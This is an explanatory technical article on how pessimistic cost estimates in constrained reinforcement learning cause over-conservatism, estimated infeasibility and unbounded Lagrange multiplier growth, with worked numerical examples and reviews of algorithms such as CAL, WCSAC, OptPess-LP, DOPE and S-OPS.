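# Over-conservatism, infeasibility and runaway multipliers caused by pessimistic cost bounds in constrained reinforcement learning

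## What is a pessimistic cost bound, and why use one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit on how much cost the agent may accumulate. For a delivery robot, the reward might count parcels delivered and the cost might count collisions. The agent has to predict its future cost from limited experience, and predictions that are too low lead to unsafe behaviour. Many designers therefore train the agent against a deliberately raised prediction, called a pessimistic cost bound. This guards against underestimating the cost, but it can also rule out safe behaviour.

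### Reward, cost and budget

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each time step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and incurs a cost c. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule that fixes the probability of each action in each state. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward under π and J_C(π) for the expected total cost, usually with a discount factor γ a little below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The problem is then

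maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. If every collision costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, d = 25 allows 25 collisions per episode, leaving discounting aside. That is an average. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the constraint limits expected accumulated cost and does not guarantee that any particular run stays under d.

Why not simply subtract the cost from the reward with some fixed weight? Because somebody would have to pick the weight. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, give this as the usual argument for keeping the two signals apart: a single reward function needs a carefully chosen trade-off between safety and performance, and in most cases nobody knows how to choose it. A budget is easier to state. The Lagrangian method then searches for the weight that makes the agent respect it:

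L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is never negative and works as a price, in units of reward, on each unit of cost. At λ = 2, behaviour that earns 3 more reward for 1 more cost still pays. At λ = 4 it no longer does. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, which is why the literature speaks of primal-dual methods. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives the basic adjustment as

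λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C(π) − d)),

with η a small step size. Take η = 0.05 and d = 25. A policy that costs 30 pushes λ up by 0.25, and one that costs 21 pulls it down by 0.2. The multiplier is thus a running sum: it accumulates constraint violation, in the wording of *CSPO* (2026). It comes to rest when the cost equals the budget, or at zero if the agent stays within the budget without any pressure.

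The agent doesn't know the true J_C, so it learns a cost critic. This is a function Q_C(s, a), normally a neural network, that predicts the total future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, with one critic for reward, Q_R, and another for cost. Training pushes the policy towards actions with a high value of Q_R − λQ_C, where λ is the multiplier. In many algorithms the cost critic also drives the multiplier. The update that Yang and colleagues use, for example, compares d with the critic's prediction rather than with the costs actually incurred. An error in the critic therefore distorts both the policy and the multiplier.

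### Why a learned cost estimate errs low

Even if errors in the critic's estimates average out to zero, their effects do not cancel, because the policy uses those estimates to select its actions.

Take two actions that both truly cost 20. Each estimate is off by 4, up or down with equal probability, independently of the other. An agent that picks the cheaper-looking action sees an estimate of 16 unless both errors happen to point upwards, so it sees 16 three times in four. The estimate for the chosen action averages 18. Its true cost is still 20. With ten such actions the average estimate drops to practically 16, since one of the ten is almost certain to look cheap. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the effect in 1993, and both Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation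 Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, apply it to costs. For noise ε with mean zero,

E[ minₐ (Q_C(s, a) + ε) ] ≤ minₐ Q_C(s, a).

The pressure grows with λ, since the policy's objective multiplies the cost error by the price.

Bootstrapping then spreads the error. The critic learns towards the target c + γQ_C(s′, a′), which is the cost just incurred plus the critic's own discounted prediction for the next state and action. If that prediction is 2 too low, the target is almost 2 too low, and selection at the earlier state adds further error. In an idealised chain where every step contributes the same selection error b, the total approaches γb/(1 − γ), or 99b when γ = 0.99. Fresh experience corrects part of this error, so real critics should drift less, but they drift systematically towards underestimating cost.

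Reward critics have the opposite problem, overestimation. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) describes the same two steps, in which a policy that maximises a critic's output exploits the critic's errors and bootstrapping propagates them. Wu and colleagues observe that a reward estimate can be wrong everywhere and still rank the actions correctly, which is all the policy needs. But a cost estimate is compared with a fixed budget. If the budget is 25, the true cost is 26 and the critic predicts 24, λ falls when it should rise.

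An agent exploits a learned cost when optimisation steers it towards places where the critic underestimates that cost. This requires no intention to cheat and no model of the critic. Gao and colleagues stress that these underestimates are most harmful where cost and reward are both high, because a dangerous region then looks both safe and attractive.

Experiments have measured this bias. Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to the soft actor-critic algorithm. SAC-Lag is off-policy, meaning that it learns from stored experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. During training, Wu and colleagues ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared the result with the critic's prediction. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent satisfied the constraint poorly. Gao and colleagues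 made the same comparison with 1,000 episodes for two other methods: Constrained Policy Optimization, which limits each policy change to a small trusted region, and PID Lagrangian, which sets λ with a feedback controller. Both consistently underestimated cost across the environments tested, so the bias occurs with more than one way of setting the multiplier. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, still name underestimation as a main reason why off-policy agents turn out unsafe.

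One could instead estimate the critic's bias and subtract it. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) treats the critic's error as an offset that shifts the effective budget, and estimates it as the critic's average prediction minus the average cost actually incurred in the current stretch of training. The paper calls this a heuristic because the two averages come from different states and different remaining horizons. The method also corrects only the average error, whereas a pessimistic bound is meant to cover the case where the critic is right on average but greatly underestimates the cost of the one action the policy has come to favor.

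### Ways to raise the estimate

The commonest recipe uses an ensemble. Wu and colleagues, whose full algorithm bears the name CAL, train E cost critics on the same data with the same architecture and different initial weights. They replace the single estimate with

Q_C^UCB(s, a) = μ(s, a) + k σ(s, a),

where μ is the mean of the E predictions, σ is their standard deviation (dividing by E), and UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The number k is the pessimism coefficient. The reasoning is that plentiful data pull all the networks towards the same answer, while in unfamiliar territory their different starting points still show. Ensemble disagreement therefore serves as a gauge of how little the agent has seen. The case for using it is strongest in what happens without it: with k = 0, CAL violated the constraint significantly more often, and on two robot-navigation tasks it never arrived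 at a policy within the budget. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) applies the same formula to offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more, and accepts a narrower set of permitted policies in return.

The pessimistic estimate is not guaranteed to bound the true cost, because the critics share their data and architecture and can all be wrong together. On one navigation task where costs were rare, Wu and colleagues found that the raised estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. Disagreement among the critics is also an imperfect measure of danger. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that it can come from limited data or unstable training, neither of which proves an action unsafe.

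A simpler rule takes the highest prediction in the ensemble, maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a), so one critic that greatly underestimates the cost cannot make an action look safe. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to check candidate actions against the remaining budget. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022) similarly samples several learned models of the environment, simulates the policy in each, and keeps the worst result.

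The maximum has no k to tune, but the number of critics sets one implicitly. For N reward critics with normally distributed predictions, *UNIQ* (2026) gives the average minimum as c(N) standard deviations below the mean, where c(N) grows roughly like √(2 log N). By symmetry, the average maximum is equally far above the mean. For five critics c is about 1.16, for ten about 1.54, and for a hundred about 2.5. Adding critics therefore makes the agent more cautious, though only slowly, whether or not the designer intends it.

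Where states and actions are few enough to list, a designer can count visits instead of training an ensemble. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, raise the estimated cost ĉ of each single step to

ĉ(s, a) + (1 + H|S|) √(Z / n(s, a)).

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s at that step of the episode, H is the number of steps per episode, |S| is the number of states, and Z is a logarithmic term that grows with the size of the problem and the confidence required. In the bracket, the 1 covers error in the estimated cost, and the H|S| covers error about where the action leads, which could cause later costs to be underestimated. The addition shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tries.

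If the starting policy is known to be strictly safe, this pessimism lets the designer prove that every policy the algorithm runs will stay within the budget, with any chosen probability below 1. The proof requires a large margin. With 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the formula still adds about 22 to the cost of a step after 100 visits, although no step can truly cost more than 1. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) tightens the part of the margin that covers transitions by using their estimated variance, so that it shrinks faster where an action's outcome is nearly certain. Other designs build the pessimism into the critic's training. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), for example, trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure.

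All of these respond to missing data. A tail-risk measure responds to something else, the luck of the individual episode. Yang and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a toy problem of two steps, where moving earns 1 reward and 1 cost, staying put earns and costs nothing, and d = 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8 and satisfies the constraint. It also moves twice, and so exceeds the budget, with probability 0.81. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), therefore constrains the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Its critic learns a mean Q_C and a variance V_C, treats the cost as normally distributed, and computes

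CVaR_α = Q_C + (φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α) √V_C,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At α = 1 this is the ordinary expected cost. At α = 0.1 the factor in front of the standard deviation is about 1.75, and at α = 0.01 about 2.67. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) runs WCSAC as a baseline with α = 0.1 and a budget of 25. If episode costs there had a standard deviation of 5, the mean would have to stay below about 16.2.

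The normal distribution is a convenient approximation, but costs often have longer tails. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, a later version of the work, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) warn that the approximation may underestimate cost. They propose a critic that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution directly and behaves more conservatively.

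The standard deviations in μ + kσ and the CVaR formula measure different things, although the formulas look almost the same. Ensemble disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data and which more data can remove. The variance in WCSAC measures aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment and in the policy's own choices. More data only makes the estimate of this variance more accurate, and the agent has to behave differently to lower it. An algorithm can track both kinds at once. Li and colleagues train several critics that each predict a set of quantiles, then use the spread between critics to measure epistemic uncertainty and the upper quantiles to measure aleatoric risk.

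### Five critics and a budget of 25

Suppose five critics predict the future cost of the same action in the same state as 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22, and the budget is d = 25. The mean is 18, and the deviations are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. Their squares average 8, so the standard deviation is √8, or about 2.83.

With k = 2, the pessimistic estimate is 18 + 5.66 = 23.7, so the action is allowed. With k = 3, it is 18 + 8.49 = 26.5, so the action is forbidden, even though none of the five critics predicts a cost above 22. The decision changes at k ≈ 2.47. Taking the maximum of the critics' predictions gives 22, the same as k = 1.41. Requiring μ + kσ to stay below 25 is equivalent to lowering the budget for the mean to 19.3 for k = 2, or to 16.5 for k = 3.

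If more data halves the disagreement between the critics, so that they predict 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20, the mean is unchanged, but the bound with k = 3 falls to 22.2 and the action becomes permissible. If 2.83 were instead the spread of actual outcomes from one episode to the next, the CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 23.0, and more data would not change it.

No formula gives the right k. In ten runs each of two variants of soft actor-critic, Cetin and Celiktutan found that the critic's bias varied with the task, the stage of training and even the random seed, and concluded that no fixed penalty could fit all these cases. They studied reward critics, but a cost critic learns the same way, and there is little reason to expect its errors to vary less.

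If the action's true cost is 19, the bound overshoots by 4.7 at k = 2 and by 7.5 at k = 3. This overshoot, the pessimistic bound minus the true cost of the same behaviour, is called the conservatism gap. A moderate gap reduces the agent's reward somewhat. A large gap may leave no policy whose pessimistic bound satisfies the constraint, even when safe policies exist. The multiplier may then grow without limit, and the agent may stop doing its task. Cost and multiplier may also oscillate.

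## When does the bound leave no policy that meets the constraint?

Write U(π) for the pessimistic bound on the cost of a policy π, and suppose for now that it really is a bound, so that U(π) ≥ J_C(π) for every π. An agent trained against it may use only policies with U(π) ≤ d. For each of these,

J_C(π) ≤ U(π) ≤ d,

so each of them truly stays within the budget. The reverse does not hold, since a safe policy may have a bound above d. The allowed policies are therefore a subset of the safe ones. Raising the bound can remove policies from this subset and never adds any, and if the bound rises far enough, none remain.

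For a single policy the test comes down to one comparison. Subtracting the true cost from both sides of U(π) ≤ d gives

U(π) − J_C(π) ≤ d − J_C(π).

The left side is the conservatism gap and the right side is the slack. A known safe policy meets the estimated constraint only if its gap is no larger than its slack. With the numbers from the earlier five-critic example, a safe baseline policy has a true cost of 19 and a budget of 25, so its slack is 6. It passes at k = 2, where the gap is 4.7, and fails at k = 3, where the gap is 7.5, even though the policy and the environment are the same. Estimated infeasibility means that every policy's gap exceeds its slack.

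The comparison works for any cost estimate, including one from an ensemble of neural networks, but the subset argument requires the bound to hold for every policy. If the critics overestimate the cost of the safe baseline and underestimate the cost of an unfamiliar, unsafe policy, the constraint may exclude the baseline and allow the unsafe policy.

A pessimistic bound tends to exclude the best policies first. A policy that maximises reward under a binding constraint has no slack, so any positive gap excludes it. If every policy has the same gap g, mixing two policies limits the lost reward. Before each episode, the agent runs the safe baseline with probability g/slack, where the slack is the baseline's, and the best safe policy otherwise. This mixture has expected cost d − g, so it passes the test, and it gives up a fraction g/slack of the best policy's advantage over the baseline. Liu and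 colleagues use a bound of this form. With a slack of 6, a gap of 1.5 loses at most a quarter of the advantage. The guaranteed share of the advantage falls steadily to zero as g approaches 6, and beyond 6 even the baseline fails the test.

### Waiting with a safe baseline

When states and actions are few enough to list, it is possible to prove how long estimated infeasibility lasts. OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, was the first algorithm with such a proof. It uses the count-based pessimistic cost given earlier, with a penalty of (1 + H|S|)√(Z/n) after n tries. The designer must also supply a safe baseline policy π_b with a known cost c_b below the budget.

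Before every episode, OptPess-LP computes the pessimistic cost of the baseline, U(π_b), and applies a rule:

- if U(π_b) ≥ (d + c_b)/2, run the baseline;
- otherwise, run the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among all those with U(π) ≤ d.

The threshold lies halfway between the baseline's true cost and the budget, so the algorithm switches only once the gap falls below half the slack. If it switched as soon as the gap equalled the whole slack, the baseline would only just meet the constraint and might be the only policy that did. The other half of the slack leaves room for policies that mostly follow the baseline but sometimes act differently.

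Running the baseline is also what brings its gap down. Each episode adds visits to the states and actions that the baseline itself uses, and so lowers the penalty on those. Actions that the baseline never takes keep their full penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of episodes spent on the baseline is at most of order

H⁴|S|³|A| / min(slack², slack),

leaving out logarithms, where |A| is the number of actions. Because OptPess-LP solves a linear program, it can test explicitly whether any policy is allowed. A primal-dual method normally has no such test, and its multiplier simply goes on rising.

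### DOPE's condition and its waiting time

DOPE, by Bura and colleagues, follows the same plan with a tighter penalty. Its pessimistic cost for one step is

ĉ(s, a) + β_c(s, a) + H β_P(s, a).

The term β_c = √(L′/n) covers error in the estimated cost. The term β_P covers error in the transition probabilities and adds up, over all possible next states s′,

√(4 P̂(1 − P̂) L / n) + 14L / (3n),

where P̂ is the estimated probability of moving to s′, and L and L′ are logarithmic terms. The factor H is there because landing in an unexpected state can add at most H to the later cost, one unit per remaining step.

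To find when the baseline passes, add up the penalties along the path it is expected to take. Call the sum of the β_c terms η and the sum of the Hβ_P terms ε. The estimated cost of the baseline may already lie η above its true cost. The algorithm then adds another η and ε on top. The gap is therefore at most 2η + ε, and the baseline is sure to pass once

2η + ε ≤ d − c_b.

This condition again compares the gap with the slack, but uses the worst-case gap. It is sufficient but not necessary, because the estimated cost may be accurate or low.

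DOPE also searches over transition models. It allows a policy if the policy's pessimistic cost is under the budget in at least one model consistent with the data. The Hβ_P penalty is meant to cover the extra cost the policy could incur if a different model is the true one. OptPess-LP can't choose among models, because it evaluates every policy in the single estimated model.

The waiting time follows from a short argument. Suppose the condition has failed in each of the first K′ episodes, all of them run with the baseline. Then 2η + ε exceeded the slack every time, and the sum over those episodes is more than K′ × slack. But the penalties shrink with experience, and Bura and colleagues show that their sum grows only like S H² √(A K′), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. So, up to constants and logarithms,

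K′ × slack < S H² √(A K′),

which gives

K′ < S² A H⁴ / slack².

Bura and colleagues call this number of episodes K_o. DOPE runs the baseline until K_o and its own choice of policy afterwards.

Halving the slack quadruples the wait, because the gap must then be half as large and it shrinks only as 1/√n. Doubling the horizon H has an even larger effect, multiplying the bound by sixteen if the slack stays the same.

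Passing the test does not free the agent all at once, either. At the moment when the baseline's worst-case gap equals its slack, the proof guarantees nothing except the baseline. Later it guarantees a mixture in which the best safe policy has a share of

(slack − gap_b) / (slack − gap_b + gap*),

where gap_b and gap* are the worst-case gaps of the baseline and the best safe policy. With a slack of 4, a baseline gap of 3 and a gap of 9 for the best policy, the share is one tenth. It approaches 1 only as both gaps disappear. Still, any positive share means that the mixture visits every state and action the best policy would visit, so the agent can start to collect the data it lacks.

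### How long is the wait in practice?

One of DOPE's test tasks concerns media streaming. A wireless base station sends packets to a device whose buffer holds from 0 to 20 of them, which makes 21 states. At each of 10 steps, the agent chooses between a fast service that delivers a packet with probability 0.9 and a slow one that delivers with probability 0.1. Each use of the fast service costs 1, and the budget is 5. The aim is to keep the buffer from running empty. The main text describes a baseline that costs 0.2 of the budget, or 1, so the slack is 4. The formula gives

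21² × 2 × 10⁴ / 4² ≈ 550,000 episodes,

before constants and logarithms. A baseline costing 3 would have half the slack, and the figure would rise to 2.2 million.

This figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate of an upper bound and does not predict when the agent will leave the baseline. Bura and colleagues report using the K_o from their proposition but do not give its value. Their appendix puts the baseline's cost at 0.1 of the budget instead of 0.2, which would make the slack 4.5 and the figure about 436,000.

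DOPE's penalty gives a firmer lower bound on the number of episodes before any policy can meet the constraint. For a run of one million episodes at 95% confidence, L is about 25. After k episodes, no action can have more than k visits, so the 14L/(3n) term, summed over 21 next states and 10 steps and multiplied by H, is at least 246,000/k. This exceeds the budget of 5 until about episode 49,000. Until then, no policy can meet the constraint under this bound, even one that never uses the fast service and so has a true cost of zero.

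The same calculation gives a far worse result for OptPess-LP. Its penalty per step is 211√(Z/n), with Z about 29 under the same assumptions. After a million episodes, the penalty still adds at least 11.3 to the baseline's cost. The algorithm may leave the baseline only when the pessimistic cost is below 3, so it would run the baseline for all million episodes.

Experiments by Bura and colleagues are consistent with this. They averaged 20 random runs on each task and measured regret, the total performance lost compared with always running the best safe policy. If an agent only repeats its baseline, its regret grows linearly. On the streaming task, DOPE's regret grew linearly at first, then slowed towards growth with the square root of the number of episodes, which indicates learning. OptPess-LP's regret was still growing linearly when DOPE's had slowed. In the second main task, a ring of three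 states with 6 steps and a budget of 3, OptPess-LP's regret again took much longer to slow. Bura and colleagues attribute this to its pessimism, which discourages exploration so strongly that it chooses the baseline for long stretches. Neither algorithm violated the constraint. OptCMDP, an older method without pessimism, learned fastest on the streaming task but violated the constraint substantially.

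A third task, on controlling an inventory, shows the waiting period most directly: DOPE's regret stopped growing linearly just after K_o.

Bura and colleagues also tried several baselines and found that less conservative ones gave slightly lower regret. In theory, a baseline that uses more of the budget leaves less slack and so lengthens the wait. But it probably also performs better, so each episode of waiting adds less regret. A designer should therefore not pick the most conservative baseline merely to shorten the wait.

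The baselines in these tests came from solving the true task under a tighter budget. That is impossible outside a simulation, where the true task is unknown. A real baseline would have to be something like an existing controller with a long safety record, and nobody could choose its slack in advance.

### A tighter penalty, and a flaw in the old one

DOPE's penalty assumes the worst about every surprise: whenever the model is wrong about the next state, the later cost could be off by as much as H. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this assumption in an algorithm called DOPE+. The error at one step is

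Σ_{s′} (P(s′) − P_k(s′)) V(s′),

where P is the true transition model, P_k is the model the algorithm uses, and V(s′) is the cost still to come from s′. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting a constant from V changes nothing. If every next state leads to the same later cost, an error in the model does no harm. What matters is how much V varies between the possible next states.

That variation cannot be large at every step. The law of total variance limits the expected sum of the per-step variances over an episode to 2H², whereas bounding each step's variance by H² would allow H³. If the sum is spread evenly over H steps, each step has a variance of at most 2H and a standard deviation of at most √(2H). The main part of the penalty therefore falls from order H to order √H, and the waiting time falls from S²AH⁴/slack² to S²AH³/slack². For the streaming task, that would mean about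 55,000 episodes instead of 550,000, again before constants.

DOPE+ lowers the leading term in the regret bound over K episodes from H³S√(AK)/slack to H^2.5 S√(AK)/slack. No algorithm can do better than order H^1.5 √(SAK), even without a constraint. If the slack is a fixed fraction of the horizon H, the DOPE+ bound has the best possible dependence on H and exceeds the lower limit by a factor of √S. The gap is larger when the slack is small.

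Yu and colleagues write DOPE's main coefficient as 2H and their own as 8√H, which is smaller only when H exceeds 16. At the streaming task's horizon of 10, DOPE+'s coefficient is about 25 and DOPE's is 20. Yu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a version of the three-state task with a horizon of 30, over 200,000 episodes and five random seeds. DOPE+ had lower regret, and neither algorithm violated the constraint. But DOPE+ also adds terms with very large constants to the penalty. With the theorem's constants, one of these terms would add more than 100,000 to the cost of every step even at the end of that run, while the budget for a whole episode is below 30. The runs presumably used smaller constants, so they support the idea behind DOPE+ more than the exact bound.

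Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in DOPE. Its proof assumes that the penalty never increases, so a baseline that passes once will always pass. But the penalty depends on the estimated probabilities as well as the number of visits. Suppose an action has led to the same next state 100 times, then leads to a new one on the next try. With L = 25, the new state's part of the penalty rises from 1.17 to 1.25 because its estimated variance is no longer zero. The baseline could then pass in one episode and fail in the next. OptPess-LP would detect this because it repeats its test before every episode. DOPE runs the baseline for K_o episodes and has no rule for returning to it afterward.

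The repair is simple. Yu and colleagues replace the penalty with a slightly larger one that depends only on the number of visits:

2√(SL/n) + 14SL/(3n),

with L now standing for their own, similar logarithmic term. This gives up DOPE's advantage for actions whose outcome is nearly certain. It leaves the order of the waiting time unchanged, because the original proof already relaxed the penalty in much the same way.

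### How much of the wait is unavoidable?

OptPess-LP and DOPE both assume that the designer knows the baseline's cost, but they still estimate it pessimistically, so the agent has to wait for the estimate to fall. Safe Optimistic Policy Search (S-OPS), which Stradi and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the known cost directly. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) describes the method and improves its analysis.

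In each episode, S-OPS picks a promising candidate policy and computes a pessimistic cost w for it. If w is above the budget, the algorithm runs the baseline with probability

p = (w − d) / (w − c_b)

and the candidate otherwise. With d = 5, c_b = 1 and w = 9, the probability is one half, and the expected cost is at most ½ × 1 + ½ × 9 = 5. S-OPS also caps w at the highest cost an episode can possibly have. In a 10-step task like the streaming one, that cap is 10, so p is never more than 5/9. The candidate would run in at least 44% of episodes from the very beginning, with no waiting period at all. If the designer knows only an upper limit on the baseline's cost, the formula uses that limit instead of c_b, and the slack that counts is correspondingly smaller.

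This is a weaker kind of safety, because the guarantee covers only the expected cost, averaged over the random choice between the two policies. In half of the episodes in the example, the agent runs a candidate whose true cost may be 9. A CMDP permits this because it constrains only the average cost. A designer who would not knowingly run an over-budget policy even once would have to keep waiting.

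A baseline with little slack still slows S-OPS down, since it makes p larger whenever w is above the budget. Zuo and Stradi therefore propose a second algorithm, MA-OPS, which first looks for a better baseline. Let ρ be the largest slack that any policy has. MA-OPS finds a policy with a slack of at least ρ/2 in about 1/(ρ × slack) episodes, where the slack is that of the original baseline, and stays within the budget throughout. It then uses the new policy as its baseline. Showing only the dependence on the number of episodes and the two slacks, its regret is of order

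√K/ρ + 1/(ρ × slack).

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that meets the constraint in every episode can improve on this order by more than logarithmic factors. The result holds for rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes.

Part of the start-up penalty for a small slack is thus unavoidable, but it can be smaller than DOPE's bound suggests. Suppose the baseline has a slack of 0.1 and the largest slack of any policy, ρ, is 2. The inverse square of the baseline's slack is 100, while 1/(ρ × slack) is 5. With ρ fixed, halving the baseline's slack doubles the penalty instead of quadrupling it. If the baseline already has the largest slack available, ρ equals its slack and the penalty again scales with the inverse square.

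These guarantees extend beyond the tabular setting. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives an algorithm with zero constraint violation in every episode for problems with a linear structure, where a list of features replaces the table of states. The algorithm switches between a known safe policy and more exploratory ones. Its regret bound does not depend on the number of states, but it still has a term proportional to the inverse square of the safety margin.

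Slack matters even when only the final policy must meet the budget. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, allow a bounded amount of violation during learning. Their algorithm underestimates costs in order to explore and compensates by lowering the budget by a fixed amount Δ. As in the gap-versus-slack comparison, some policy is sure to fit the lowered budget as long as Δ is no larger than the slack ρ. Suppose the final policy's reward may fall short of the best by up to α. If the policy may also exceed the budget by α, learning takes about SAH³/α² episodes, regardless of the slack. If it must not exceed the budget at all, learning takes about SAH⁵/(α²ρ²) episodes. With H = 10, the strict requirement multiplies the number of episodes by about 6 when ρ = 4 and by 625 when ρ = 0.4.

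The budget can also be uncertain. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) studies tasks in which the agent must estimate the budget. A pessimistic estimate reduces the slack, just as a raised cost does, and the paper's guarantees depend on the slack that remains.

With zero slack, the safest policy costs exactly d. Any positive gap then makes this kind of pessimism exclude that policy, along with every other policy whose gap is at least as large. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) covers this case, in which no policy lies strictly inside the budget. When costs are random, its algorithm keeps both regret and total violation to order √K, without letting low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but the guarantee no longer rules out violations during learning.

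## What happens to the multiplier when the bound cannot be met?

A primal-dual method relies on a large enough multiplier to bring the estimated cost down to the budget. If every policy's estimated cost exceeds the budget, no such multiplier exists.

### Growth without limit

Let d + δ be the lowest pessimistic bound that any policy can reach, with δ > 0. Whatever the policy does, its bound exceeds the budget by at least δ, so every update adds at least ηδ to the multiplier. After n updates,

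λₙ ≥ λ₀ + nηδ.

In the five-critic example, k = 3 gave a bound of about 26.5 against a budget of 25. Suppose no policy can reduce this bound and the critics' disagreement does not shrink. The bound exceeds the budget by 1.485 before rounding, so with a step size of η = 0.05, each update adds about 0.074 to the multiplier λ. Starting from zero, λ reaches about 7.4 after 100 updates, 74 after 1,000 and 743 after 10,000.

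As λ grows, reward counts for less in the objective. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one, so the weight on reward is 1/(1 + λ). It falls to 12% after 100 updates, 1.3% after 1,000 and about 0.1% after 10,000. The true cost in that example was only 19, so an accurate estimate would have lowered λ by 0.3 at every update until it reached zero.

Wu and colleagues adjust λ at every gradient step and, on most of their tasks, take 20 gradient steps per environment step. At that rate, 10,000 updates to λ take only 500 environment steps.

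The same result follows from the optimisation problem itself. For a given λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. The multiplier update searches for the λ that makes D as small as possible, which is called the dual problem. If no policy can earn more than R_max in total, then

D(λ) ≤ R_max − λδ,

and the right-hand side falls forever as λ grows. The dual problem has no finite solution, so there is nowhere for λ to settle. The update rule is working as designed, moving downhill on a slope that has no bottom.

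### The multiplier can rise before infeasibility

Even when some policy does meet the constraint, λ may have to be very large. A standard argument shows how large. Suppose a safe policy π_s has slack ξ > 0, an assumption known as Slater's condition. Let λ* be the multiplier that minimises D, and R* the best reward available within the budget. Since D(λ*) is a maximum over all policies, it is at least as large as the value for π_s:

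D(λ*) ≥ J_R(π_s) + λ*ξ.

Strong duality means that D(λ*) = R*. Substituting this and rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (R* − J_R(π_s)) / ξ,

which is the reward gap divided by the slack. At any higher price, the safe policy's unused budget would be worth more than the reward it gives up. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove this limit for discounted problems. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) has a similar result for long-run average reward.

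Strong duality, meaning that D(λ*) equals R*, is the less obvious assumption. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves it for bounded rewards when Slater's condition holds and the agent may use any randomised policy. The proof treats the best attainable reward as a function of the budget. Mixing two policies gives every combination of reward and cost on the line between them, so this function is concave, which is enough to close the gap between D(λ*) and R*. A neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is small if the network is flexible enough, but *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that strong duality does not hold in general for restricted policy classes.

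An ensemble bound such as μ + kσ may also break the mixing argument, because the bound of a mixture need not equal the average of the two bounds. By definition, D(λ*) is no larger than D(0), the best reward with no constraint. Replacing R* with D(0) therefore gives a looser limit on λ* that still holds without strong duality, as long as some policy has a bound strictly below the budget.

Pessimism shrinks the denominator of the limit on λ*, because it reduces the safe policy's slack by that policy's conservatism gap. With a reward gap of 50 and a true slack of 10, λ* is at most 5. A conservatism gap of 8 leaves a slack of 2 and raises the limit to 25. A conservatism gap of 9.9 raises it to 500. At 10, the slack is zero and there is no finite limit. The numerator cannot grow, because a valid upper bound on cost can only remove policies from the feasible set, so it never raises the best available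 reward.

These are ceilings, and λ* may be well below them. λ* equals the slope of the reward curve at the budget, which is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the budget grows. Suppose the best reward at an expected cost of c is 50√((c − 15)/10) for c of at least 15. This matches the example, with a reward of 0 at a cost of 15 and 50 at a cost of 25. With d = 25 and accurate costs, λ* is 2.5. If every policy has a conservatism gap of 8, the agent must keep its true cost at 17, where the reward is 22 and λ* is 5.6. At a gap of 9.9, the reward is 5 and λ* is 25.

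If the curve were instead a straight line from 0 to 50, λ* would stay at 5 for every gap below 10 and have no finite value for gaps above 10. A rising multiplier can therefore be a sign of approaching infeasibility, but infeasibility can also approach while the multiplier stays steady.

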